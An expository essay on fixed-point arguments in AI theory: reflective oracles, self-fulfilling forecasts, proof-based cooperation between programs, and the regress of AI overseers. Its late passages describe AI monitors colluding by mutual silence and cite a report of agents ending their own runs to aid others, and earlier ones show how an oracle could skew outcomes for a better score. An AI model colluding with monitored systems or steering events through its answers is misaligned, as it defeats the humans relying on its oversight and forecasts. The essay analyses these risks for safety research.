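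Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a theorem in 2001 that is harder to dismiss. They add a small random number, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff in the game of matching pennies. A rational player randomises only if its options are exactly equal in value, and after this change they almost never are, so the players don't randomise. If they also learned to predict each other, one would exploit the other's predictable moves, so they can't learn to do so.

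Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the way the oracle fills in the probabilities of machines that never halt can shift the players' beliefs enough to make two options exactly equal in value. The reply is correct, but it limits the cases their result covers. Foster and Young's theorem still holds when payoffs vary in the way it assumes, and the equilibrium depends on exact ties that no physical system could be expected to maintain.

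### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI plans its future actions but doesn't predict them, so it can plan badly if something interferes with its decisions. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. An agent like AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

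Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, chooses only its current action and predicts its later ones with a learned model of its own behaviour. Their argument that it eventually performs as well as AIXI requires Self-AIXI's own strategy to be among those it considers, but they gave no class of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that it is true for the reflective class.

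An agent that can predict itself may still not trust itself. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to reach a nearby island and swims very well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. If it isn't sure it will swim, it may never jump in, and so never learn that it would have swum. Catt and colleagues' argument relies on a technical condition that excludes such cases. Meulemans and colleagues show that this condition fails for the kind of prior AIXI uses.

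A predictor that belongs to its own class also learns some patterns that ordinary predictors can miss. Kusum considers a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore and colleagues had shown that Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, can fail to learn the rule for the even bits if someone uses its forecasts to choose the odd bits.

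Kusum proves that the reflective predictor does learn the rule. The proof uses a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd bits. With a reflective oracle, this hypothesis is in the class, so the predictor's probability for the sequence stays above some fixed fraction of the hypothesis's probability. The two agree on all odd bits, so the ratio of the predictor's probability to the hypothesis's can fall only on even bits. Because that ratio stays above the fixed fraction, the predictor's probability for the correct even bit approaches 1. If the fraction is 1/1000, for example, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most nine times, because a tenth time would reduce the ratio to 1/1024 or lower.

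The contrary program that defeats predictors with definite oracles doesn't defeat this one. The program can query the oracle on whether the predictor's forecast is above 1/2 and output the less likely bit. But if the forecast is exactly 1/2, the oracle's answer is random and so is the program's output, which makes the forecast correct.

### An oracle for the predictor alone

Some of the reflective predictor's beliefs come from machines that never halt, and the oracle fills in these machines' missing probabilities arbitrarily. Meulemans and colleagues propose a different oracle that avoids this. Their *reflective universal inductor* is a mixture of all machines that use the oracle, within certain limits, and the oracle answers questions only about this mixture's predictions. Machines that never halt add nothing to the mixture. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists for every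 suitable prior, but don't know whether it is unique.

The inductor predicts the agent's actions together with everything else, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. This also makes the agent more like today's language-model agents, which use one learned model to predict both actions and observations. But all agents must have the same prior, and each machine may make only a limited number of oracle calls per output, so the agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Agents with an ordinary reflective oracle can have different priors and plan without a limit.

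### One oracle for everyone

Even an ordinary reflective oracle has to be the same for all players. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each chooses left or right. Each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to go right, and goes right if the answer is "yes". One reflective oracle answers "yes" to both, so both go right. Another answers "no" to both, so both go left. A third answers both at random, and the drivers crash half the time. All three satisfy the definition, but if one driver uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, both drivers predict each other wrongly.

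The oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the players reach, a problem that drivers without a traffic rule would have to solve themselves. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a common oracle is critical and hard to justify, but suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Wyeth mentions choosing a "cooperative" oracle for agents that meet copies of themselves, but had not yet studied the idea. The common-oracle assumption is much less demanding for a single agent that predicts only itself and an environment without an oracle.

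Real agents also can't wait for the search by Leike and colleagues to converge. If they stop it early and use the answers found so far, they are relying on an ordinary program, which an opponent with somewhat more computing time can run and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Sharing the same approximation helps players who want to coordinate, but it doesn't protect a player whose opponent wants to be unpredictable.

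For ideal agents that randomise and share a reflective oracle, a fixed point therefore dissolves the claim that equally powerful agents can't consistently predict each other. The diagonal argument still holds for ordinary programs, even those that can flip coins. It rules out a program that learns to predict every other program, but not one that learns to predict a limited class of opponents, as in the prisoner's dilemma example.

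Even for ideal agents, a consistent prediction may be uninformative. The two drivers can be certain of each other's choice because both want the same outcome. In matching pennies, however, a player can do no better than predict that the opponent will show heads with probability 1/2, which the player could have guessed without an oracle.

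## Can a forecast stay true after it is published?

Unlike players in matching pennies, who keep their predictions to themselves, a forecaster who publishes predictions lets everyone react to them. This is a problem for *oracle AI*, a long-standing proposal to make advanced AI safer by building systems that only answer questions. People ask questions so that they can act on the answers, and their actions may make the answers false. For example, if a navigation service announces that a road is clear, drivers will switch to that road and fill it up.

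### Predicting one's own decisions

In *Pessimism about AI Safety*, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a related objection, the *self-prediction argument*, about an AI that obtains a prediction of its own behaviour.

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If some algorithm could predict whether a sufficiently intelligent AI will act safely, the AI could run that algorithm. It could then predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that affects its safety.
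3. So there is no such algorithm.

They defend the second step by arguing that a safety predictor must be simpler than the AI it judges, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI can run anything much simpler than itself. The first step rests on their intuition that deliberating means weighing reasons, and that no one can know the result without doing the weighing.

Even if that intuition is right, a safety prediction only has to establish that the result will be acceptable, not what it will be. A chess program that generates only legal moves will play a legal move, and it can verify this before it starts to consider which one.

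A theorem supports the argument if the AI is a *contrarian*, which runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor is then wrong for the same reason that nobody can give the red and green box a correct prediction. But this applies only to an AI disposed to contradict predictions, and an AI that is told of a prediction that it will keep a promise can still keep it.

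Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover probabilistic predictions. People often predict their own decisions with high confidence, such as not having ice cream for dinner. In a follow-up post, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn calls the argument from intuition inessential and relies instead on the halting problem, which rules out only a predictor that works for every program.

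### Three kinds of reaction

Probabilities make the problem easier to analyse. Let the *reaction function* f(p) be the probability that an event happens if the forecaster announces probability p. A forecast is *consistent* if it is still correct after everyone has reacted to it, which means that f(p) = p, so p is a fixed point of f.

Suppose a navigation service announces that the probability of a traffic jam is p, and drivers' reactions make the actual probability 0.9 − 0.6p. If it announces 0, drivers crowd onto the road and the probability is 90%, but if it announces 1, many stay away and the probability is 30%. The forecast stays true after it is announced only if p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which has one solution, p = 0.5625. The service could also find this number by repeatedly correcting its forecast. Starting from 0.9, the first three corrected forecasts are 0.36, 0.684 and 0.4896. This regress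 converges because each error is 60% of the previous one, in the opposite direction.

Now suppose the road authority diverts all traffic if p is at least 0.5 and otherwise does nothing, in which case a jam is certain. Then f(p) is 1 if p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. As with the box whose response jumps at 1/2, no forecast is consistent.

Finally, let the event be a bank run, with f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. Depositors who hear that a run is unlikely leave their money in the bank, and those who hear that it is likely withdraw it. The equation f(p) = p rearranges to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the consistent forecasts are 0, 0.5 and 1. The forecaster can therefore truthfully announce either that there will be a run or that there won't.

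### Brouwer's theorem

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting is impossible, because an authoritative forecast changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two independent replies from 1954, one by Herbert Simon and the other by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. Simon wrote about elections, in which a published poll may attract voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog, and Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices. Both replies showed that some forecast will remain true after it is published whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

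For a single probability, the reason is the same as for the box with a continuous response. The graph of f, drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil, must touch the diagonal, where f(p) = p.

The proof for forecasts with more than two outcomes requires Brouwer's theorem: every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set in finitely many dimensions to itself has a fixed point. A set is *convex* if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. With three outcomes, a forecast is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty in one outcome. The proof goes as follows.

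1. Cut the triangle into many small triangles. Label each of their corners p with an outcome that has a positive probability under p and doesn't become more likely when the forecaster announces p. There is always one, because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after the announcement, so they can't all rise.
2. The three corners of the large triangle then have three different labels, and each point on a side has the label of one of that side's two ends. By a result called Sperner's lemma, some small triangle must have all three labels.
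3. Repeat this with smaller and smaller triangles. Some of the triangles with three labels close in on a single point. Since f is continuous, none of the three probabilities rises when the forecaster announces that point. Their sum doesn't change, so none of them falls either, and the point is a fixed point.

The 1954 proofs dissolve the objection that publishing a forecast always makes it false, provided that people's reactions are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the theory of rational expectations in economics built on these proofs, but that some critics think social reactions are rarely continuous. Whether they are depends on who is reacting. If a million drivers each change routes at a different announced probability, total traffic changes in tiny steps and the reaction is nearly continuous, but if a single authority acts at a fixed threshold, the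 reaction jumps there.

### Forecasting a contrarian

The 1954 proofs also don't show how to find a consistent forecast when nobody knows f. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can learn to make forecasts that are right on average, even if the reaction jumps. In one example, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a threshold.

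One algorithm that Perdomo uses works from a record of past errors, each equal to the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. For each possible new forecast p, it adds up these errors, giving more weight to errors at forecasts close to p. If the sum is positive at p = 1, it announces 1. If the sum is negative at both p = 0 and p = 1, it announces 0. Otherwise, it announces a p where the sum is zero. Such a p exists because the forecaster chooses weights that vary continuously with p. The argument from the pencil drawing therefore applies to the forecaster's own records, however abruptly people react. Over n forecasts, the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

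A forecaster can get a similar result for the road authority with a threshold at 0.5 by announcing 0.49 on half of all days and 0.5 on the others. Jams then happen on half of all days, close to the average forecast of 0.495. But a jam happens every time the forecast is 0.49 and never when it is 0.5, so the forecasts pass only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. Each forecast is still badly wrong on the day it is made, because the authority, unlike a machine that queries a reflective oracle, sees the exact number before it acts. The diagonal argument therefore still holds for exact forecasts of a single contrarian.

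Forecasts that are right on average may also be useless. In another of Perdomo's examples, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 otherwise. A forecaster who alternates between 0.5 and a slightly higher number is right on average, but the forecasts are no more informative than a coin flip. The event happens 1% of the time if the forecaster announces 0, and 99% of the time if the forecaster announces 1. Both of these forecasts are slightly wrong but much more informative. However, a forecaster who can choose between them also largely determines whether the event happens.

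### Why rewarding accuracy is not enough

Developers might hope to avoid this by rewarding an oracle only for accuracy. The usual tool is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters the best expected score if they report what they believe. One such rule penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between it and the outcome. If the real probability is q, the expected penalty for forecasting p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). A forecaster who can't influence q minimizes this penalty by reporting p = q.

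*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honest forecasts when forecasts influence events. If publishing a forecast p makes the event's probability q = f(p), the forecaster can also reduce the penalty by making the event more predictable, which lowers q(1 − q).

Suppose that announcing a probability p makes an event happen with probability f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06. The only consistent forecast is 0.6, which has an expected squared-error penalty of 0.24. If the forecaster announces 1, the event happens 96% of the time and the expected penalty is only 0.04. The forecaster therefore scores better by making a false forecast that makes the event more likely.

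This problem arises with ordinary reactions too. At a consistent forecast, a small change in p has almost no effect on (p − q)², but it changes q(1 − q) unless the reaction is flat at that point or q is exactly 1/2. So moving the forecast slightly in one of the two directions usually lowers the penalty. In the first traffic example, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.545, which makes the real probability about 0.573. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for reaction functions drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the best-scoring forecast is almost never consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

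For questions with two possible outcomes, they find scoring rules that make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as desired, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the outcome's probability changes in reaction to the forecast. But these rules reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction within a given limit.

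An oracle that always gave consistent forecasts could still choose among them. In the bank example, the expected penalty is 0.25 for announcing 0.5 and zero for announcing either 0 or 1. The oracle therefore has a reason to avoid 0.5, but it scores equally well whether it saves the bank or ruins it. Any slight preference it picked up in training could determine which it does, and its forecasting record would remain perfect either way.

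Oesterheld and colleagues suggest grading each forecast against a real probability that is held fixed, so that the oracle gains nothing by influencing events. An oracle that repeatedly updates its forecast to match what its last forecast caused can reach a consistent forecast without having selected it for any purpose. In the bank example, an oracle that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197 and eventually 0, while one that starts at 0.6 moves toward 1. The bank's fate then depends on the oracle's starting forecast rather than on the oracle's choice.

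### Taking the choice away from the predictor

Another way to avoid the choice is to ask how likely the event would be if nobody read the answer, so that there is no reaction to take into account. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes such *counterfactual* oracles as potentially much safer, to the degree that they lead the AI to ignore the consequences of its answers. But anyone who reads the answer knows that its assumption is false. In the bank example, if the probability of a run would be 40% without a forecast, publishing that number lowers the probability to 35%.

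*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original question but separates predicting from choosing. The proposed system, Scientist AI, has a Predictor that learns from a fixed set of data. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its published answers. The Predictor estimates what would happen if the system published each possible answer, so it estimates f without having to find a fixed point. A separate program, the Scaffold, selects what to publish.

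If several forecasts are consistent, the Scaffold picks one by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. In the bank example, it could announce 0 and save the bank. If no forecast is consistent, it can publish one that comes as close as possible to being consistent. For the road authority that would be 0.5, which is still wrong by 50 percentage points.

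This lets people see who makes the choice and on what grounds, though it doesn't make the choice neutral. The approach also depends on the Predictor's honesty, because the Scaffold relies on its estimates. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, but their proof assumes that training doesn't happen to favour dangerous ones too strongly.

### Answering with a set of probabilities

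*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes a rule for the Scaffold that leaves no further choices once people adopt it. The oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle reports the set C. The empty set stands for declining to answer, so f(∅) is the *baseline*, the probability of the event if people get no information.

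Someone who hears the answer C may narrow it down to a smaller set and act on that. Heitzig therefore defines F(C) as the set of all values f(C′), where C′ is any subset of C, including C itself and the empty set. The answer is self-consistent if F(C) = C. Every subset that someone might act on then leads to a probability in C, and every probability in C results from at least one of these subsets.

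Such a set exists because, by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, every order-preserving map from a *complete lattice* to itself has a least fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every group of members has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. The sets of probabilities, ordered by inclusion, form a complete lattice, and F preserves the order because a larger set has more subsets.

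1. Let M be the intersection of all sets C for which F(C) is contained in C. There is at least one such C, the set of all probabilities.
2. M is contained in each such C, so F(M) is contained in F(C) and therefore in C. Since this holds for all of them, F(M) is contained in M.
3. Applying F to both sides shows that F(F(M)) is contained in F(M). So F(M) is itself one of the sets C, and M is contained in it. Therefore F(M) = M.
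4. Every other fixed point is also one of the sets C, so it contains M.

Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this doesn't need continuity, and it singles out one fixed point. The oracle reports M.

M can be an awkward mixture of intervals and isolated points, so Heitzig also gives a version in which the oracle may report only intervals. The answer is then simply the interval from the baseline to the consistent forecast that repeated updating reaches from there, provided two conditions hold. The reaction to a single probability p must be continuous and never fall as p rises, and the reaction to an interval must lie within the range of reactions to the probabilities in it.

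The bank example meets the condition on single probabilities. If the baseline is 40%, repeated updating leads to 0, and the oracle reports "between 0 and 40%". If the baseline is 60%, it reports "between 60% and 100%". Heitzig also describes an even-handed variant, which has to include the baseline and every consistent forecast. Here that would be the whole range from 0 to 100%, so depositors would learn nothing from it.

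The rule can be imprecise even when only one forecast is consistent. In the first traffic example, that forecast is 0.5625. But with a baseline of 0.7, and if reactions to intervals stay within the same limits as before, the smallest self-consistent interval runs from 0.48 to 0.7. For the road authority, the interval is always the whole range, which a contrarian can't falsify because it rules nothing out.

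Heitzig doesn't try to stop answers from influencing events, since people consult an oracle to be influenced. The influence can still be large, and it can depend on small differences in the baseline. Suppose depositors react to the midpoint of the interval they hear. If the baseline is 0.49, the oracle reports "between 0 and 49%" and the probability of a run is about 15%. If the baseline is 0.51, it reports "between 51% and 100%" and the probability is about 85%.

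A predictor that misjudged the baseline by two percentage points, by accident or because of a hidden preference, could therefore determine what happens to the bank. The error would be hard to catch, because we see only the outcome that follows the answer the oracle gives. Heitzig lists estimating reactions to other answers as an open problem. The oracle's developers could make it randomly decline to answer and compare the outcomes with its estimated baseline, but this works only for questions that come up often, not for one that comes up only once.

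## Can programs that read each other's code agree to cooperate without an endless regress?

Suppose two players meet once in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will defect. But if the players are programs that read each other's code before they move, each can try to predict the other, by running its code or by proving things about it, and make its own cooperation depend on that prediction.

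The simplest program of this kind cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program, since the other copy would then defect. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for such pairs in 2004. Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that this equilibrium is fragile. If someone adds a comment to one copy or translates it into another programming language, both programs defect.

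The rule "I'll cooperate if you will" would be more flexible, but it seems to lead to the same regress as in matching pennies, where two players that simulate each other never move. Having the programs look for proofs instead of simulating each other doesn't seem to help, because each waits for a proof about the other, which is also waiting. Critch put a version of this puzzle to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none at first gave the right answer with a valid argument.

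### How two FairBots cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Suppose two FairBots meet. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. The following argument, which Vladimir Slepnev discovered, shows that both are true.

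1. PA can read the code, so it proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. From lines 1 and 2, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so it cooperates. The argument depends only on the rule each program follows, so the two programs can have different code.

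Löb's theorem also stops an agent from approving a successor that uses the same theory. That agent needs □φ → φ for statements it has not proved, which the theorem rules out. The FairBots get □φ → φ from their own code, because they act on any proof they find, and Löb's theorem then gives them φ.

Two FairBots cooperate because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation, and the four lines above show that there is one. Mutual defection may seem just as consistent, but it would happen only if neither found a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also examines CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument with the two actions swapped, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot.

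FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect and score one point more. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot would defect against that program, because its search for a proof of cooperation would fail. But PA can't prove that the search would fail, because it would then prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore searches for this second proof in the stronger theory PA+1. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

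No program does best against every opponent, however. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

### A shorter proof

James Payor found a lemma that can replace Löb's theorem in arguments like this. GreaterWrong's *Payor's Lemma* says the lemma is interesting because it is simpler and may extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Suppose each member cooperates if it can prove □x → x, which means that a proof of x would be enough to make everyone cooperate. PA then proves □(□x → x) → x. By Payor's lemma, whenever PA proves a statement of this form, it also proves x. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, gives the whole proof in six lines:

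1. x → (□x → x), which is true by logic alone.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by the first two derivability conditions.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by the first condition.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof doesn't need the third condition or a specially constructed sentence that refers to itself. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates that this approach makes the argument for group cooperation about a third as long.

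For agents that rely on exact proofs, Payor's lemma is convenient but proves nothing that Löb's theorem can't, because Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x. *Comparing Payor and Löb* explains why the lemma could matter more for uncertain agents. An agent may be confident that its belief about x is accurate without thinking that x is likely, so Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilities.

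Payor's proof does carry over when the box again means "at least 99% probability", even though the second derivability condition then fails in general. The proof uses that condition only in line 2, where x logically implies □x → x. A consistent agent gives □x → x at least as high a probability as x, so line 2 still holds. The other lines hold too if the agent gives every theorem at least 99% probability. *Comparing Payor and Löb* leaves open how to turn the lemma into a general procedure for making decisions.

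### Searches that have to stop

FairBot as described might search forever, so Critch studies a version that stops and defects if it finds no proof of at most k symbols. Two of these FairBots cooperate once k is large enough. Their proof of cooperation therefore doesn't have to describe one program's search, then the other program's search within it, and so on without end, because such a proof would exceed any limit.

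Critch proves this with a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k both cooperate. PA proves, for all k at once, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. The theorem then implies that PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The proof must also be short enough for the FairBots to find. A single general proof in PA, of fixed length, covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k adds only a few lines, since k can be written in about log k digits. Suppose the general proof has a million symbols, and inserting k takes ten symbols for each of its binary digits. A FairBot with a limit of 500,000 would stop searching before it reached the proof. With a limit of two million, which has 21 binary digits, the proof has about 1,000,210 symbols and is well within the limit. Löb's argument also refers to proofs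 of limited length at several steps, but these limits can grow much more slowly than k.

The result extends to programs with different code and different limits. It requires each program to cooperate whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will, and to allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code. Nobody has calculated the threshold for a real proof system, and *Math for AI safety* lists doing so as an open problem.

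### Simulating the opponent, most of the time

A program can also avoid the regress without proofs. An *ε-grounded FairBot* cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move. When two of them meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the average number of levels is 1/ε. For ε = 0.05, the average is 20, and the chance of going beyond 100 is about 0.6%. The simulation ends with probability 1, and the last program always cooperates. Every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

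Cooperating is also the best reply to the grounded FairBot. If an opponent cooperates with probability q, the grounded FairBot cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q. With the payoffs above, the opponent's expected score is 1.1 + 0.9q, which is highest at q = 1. An opponent that always defects gets 1.1 points instead of 2. The drawback is that the grounded FairBot still cooperates with it 5% of the time, while the proof-based FairBot never does.

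The method is practical only if simulating a program takes little longer than running it directly. If each level slowed everything inside it by more than about 5%, the average running time would be infinite, because the slowdown would compound faster than the chance of reaching deeper levels shrinks. A program that can run the opponent's code directly, at full speed, avoids this problem.

Proof-based and simulation-based programs can also cooperate with each other, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) discusses. If the proof-based FairBot cooperates, the grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate too. A proof that the proof-based FairBot cooperates would therefore lead it to cooperate, so, again by Löb's theorem, both programs cooperate.

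A fixed point therefore answers the objection that programs following the rule "I'll cooperate if you will" can never reach a decision. The regress comes from always simulating the opponent, and programs avoid it if they search for proofs instead or sometimes cooperate without simulating.

### What a computer has checked

Duclaux and colleagues formalized the theory of these proof-searching programs in Lean. They confirmed that two FairBots with limited searches cooperate, and they proved an efficiency assumption that the bounded version of Löb's theorem needs. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean.

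They also determine what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot with the same limit, which was an open problem. The proof system treats "cooperate" and "defect" as interchangeable symbols, so swapping them turns any proof into another of the same length. The swap also turns FairBot into CupodBot and vice versa. The two programs can't both take the same action, because the swap would then show that both take the opposite one. So exactly one of them cooperates. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

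Another result concerns a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". If its search limit is large enough, it defects against everyone. This corrects a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, which claimed that the program cooperates with one that always cooperates. A proof of the conditional would make the program defect, which would make the conditional true because its condition would be false. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the five-dollar bill by similar reasoning, so a natural description of good behaviour can produce a bad fixed point.

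Diagonal arguments still limit what these programs can find out. One such program searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, the search must fail, so the program defects. If a proof of at most k symbols could show this, the program would have found it and cooperated. So proving that a search fails can take more symbols than the search allows. Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, including pairings of a program with itself. The other nine depend on whether the proof system can prove in about n symbols that it has no contradiction of about n symbols. The known polynomial bounds don't answer this.

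### When programs see only part of each other

The results so far assume that each program knows the other's exact code. Barasz and colleagues call this assumption artificial and note that the proof searches might take impractically long. Nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave, even with access to its weights.

Duclaux and colleagues therefore tested what happens with less information. They had eight programs play a prisoner's dilemma and simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores became more common. When the programs had full information, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. This result assumed outcomes for two undecided pairings, and assuming the opposite outcomes lowered the number to 959.

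With partial information, each program receives probabilities for which of the eight it is facing. It cooperates if the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with add up to at least a set threshold. Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency by how much this information reduces uncertainty about the opponent's identity. When the threshold was 80% and the information was based on behaviour, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 50%, cooperation required 14% transparency, and with a threshold of 100%, it required full transparency. These sharp transitions disappear under the opposite assumption about the undecided pairings, and we can't infer the numbers for real AI systems from results for eight small programs.

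A theorem in the same paper shows that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game. For example, a program that sees only how its opponent behaves on a few test inputs can't safely rely on it to cooperate on other inputs.

Cooperation between AIs isn't always good for people. Some safety methods have AI systems monitor or argue against each other. If each AI would gain by reporting the other but both would do better if neither did, they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means collusion. A FairBot would stay silent whenever it could prove that the other would. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that developers limit what such systems can learn about each other, but this may not be enough, because AIs can collude without proofs. Their paper cites reports on the July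 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which some OpenAI agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

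## Does oversight need an endless chain of overseers?

Besides the risk of collusion, using AI systems to check other AI systems raises the question of who checks the overseers. Developers use AI overseers because people can't evaluate all the work of a powerful AI, but people may not be able to evaluate the overseer either. A second overseer could check the first and a third could check the second, but nobody would check the last one. *FormalJudge* (2026), which proposes a way to oversee AI agents, opens with the Roman poet Juvenal's version of this question: "Who will watch the watchmen?"

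The claim that oversight needs an endless chain of overseers is an objection to *scalable oversight*, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI. The objection makes the computational claim that no overseer at any level can decide whether the system below it is safe. It also makes a claim about justification, that even if an overseer always gives the right answer, nobody has established that it does.

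### Will a safe system stay safe after it changes itself?

Gumbau Mezquita argues for the computational claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026). The argument starts with a single system that rewrites itself. A total computable function Φ takes the code of each version and returns the code of the next. Gumbau Mezquita makes two assumptions about Φ.

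1. What the next version does depends only on what the current version does, not on how its code is written.
2. Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It also turns the program that never outputs anything, which counts as unsafe here, into another unsafe program.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next version will keep the current one's safety status. The first assumption implies that keeping the same status is a property of a program's behaviour. The second implies that the silent program has this property and at least one safe program lacks it, so the property is non-trivial and Rice's theorem applies.

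Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program's next version will be safe, even if we know the current one is. This doesn't follow from the paper's example, where a program is safe if it halts on every input. The next version gives the same answer as the current one on input 0 and runs forever on all other inputs. It is therefore never safe, and an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct. The only undecidable question here is whether the current version is safe.

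The conclusion holds for some other choices of Φ. Suppose a program is safe if it halts on input 0, and the next version treats each input n as the current version treats n + 1. Given any machine M, we can write a program that halts immediately on input 0 and runs M on input 1. This program is safe now, and the next version is safe if and only if M halts. But this argument, like Rice's theorem and Gumbau Mezquita's earlier argument from Trakhtenbrot's theorem, rules out only a method that works for every program.

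Developers can also choose how a system may change. Suppose it installs a new version only after a fixed checker has accepted a proof that the new version is safe. A safe system then stays safe through any number of changes, as long as the proofs are sound and nothing bypasses the checker. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, with some loss of capacity for self-improvement. But a system restricted in this way can keep changing forever, so its behaviour does not have to stop changing for its future safety to be certified.

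### A tower of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita then considers a tower in which each system supervises the one below. The theorem about towers assumes that every supervisor can run any program and modifies itself in the disruptive way described above. No algorithm can then decide whether a supervisor will still do its job correctly after its next change. Any supervisor added at the top has the same problem, so the top supervisor has no certificate however tall the tower is. Every certificate about the AI at the bottom depends on that supervisor.

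A supervisor that sees only how a system responds to a fixed set of inputs will miss changes in how the system responds to other inputs. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor must be at least as expressive as the system to see all of its behaviour, and must therefore be a general AI itself.

Like Agarwal's argument about limited evidence, this one covers only supervisors that judge a system by its responses to sample inputs. It doesn't apply to a supervisor that can read the system's code or a proof about it.

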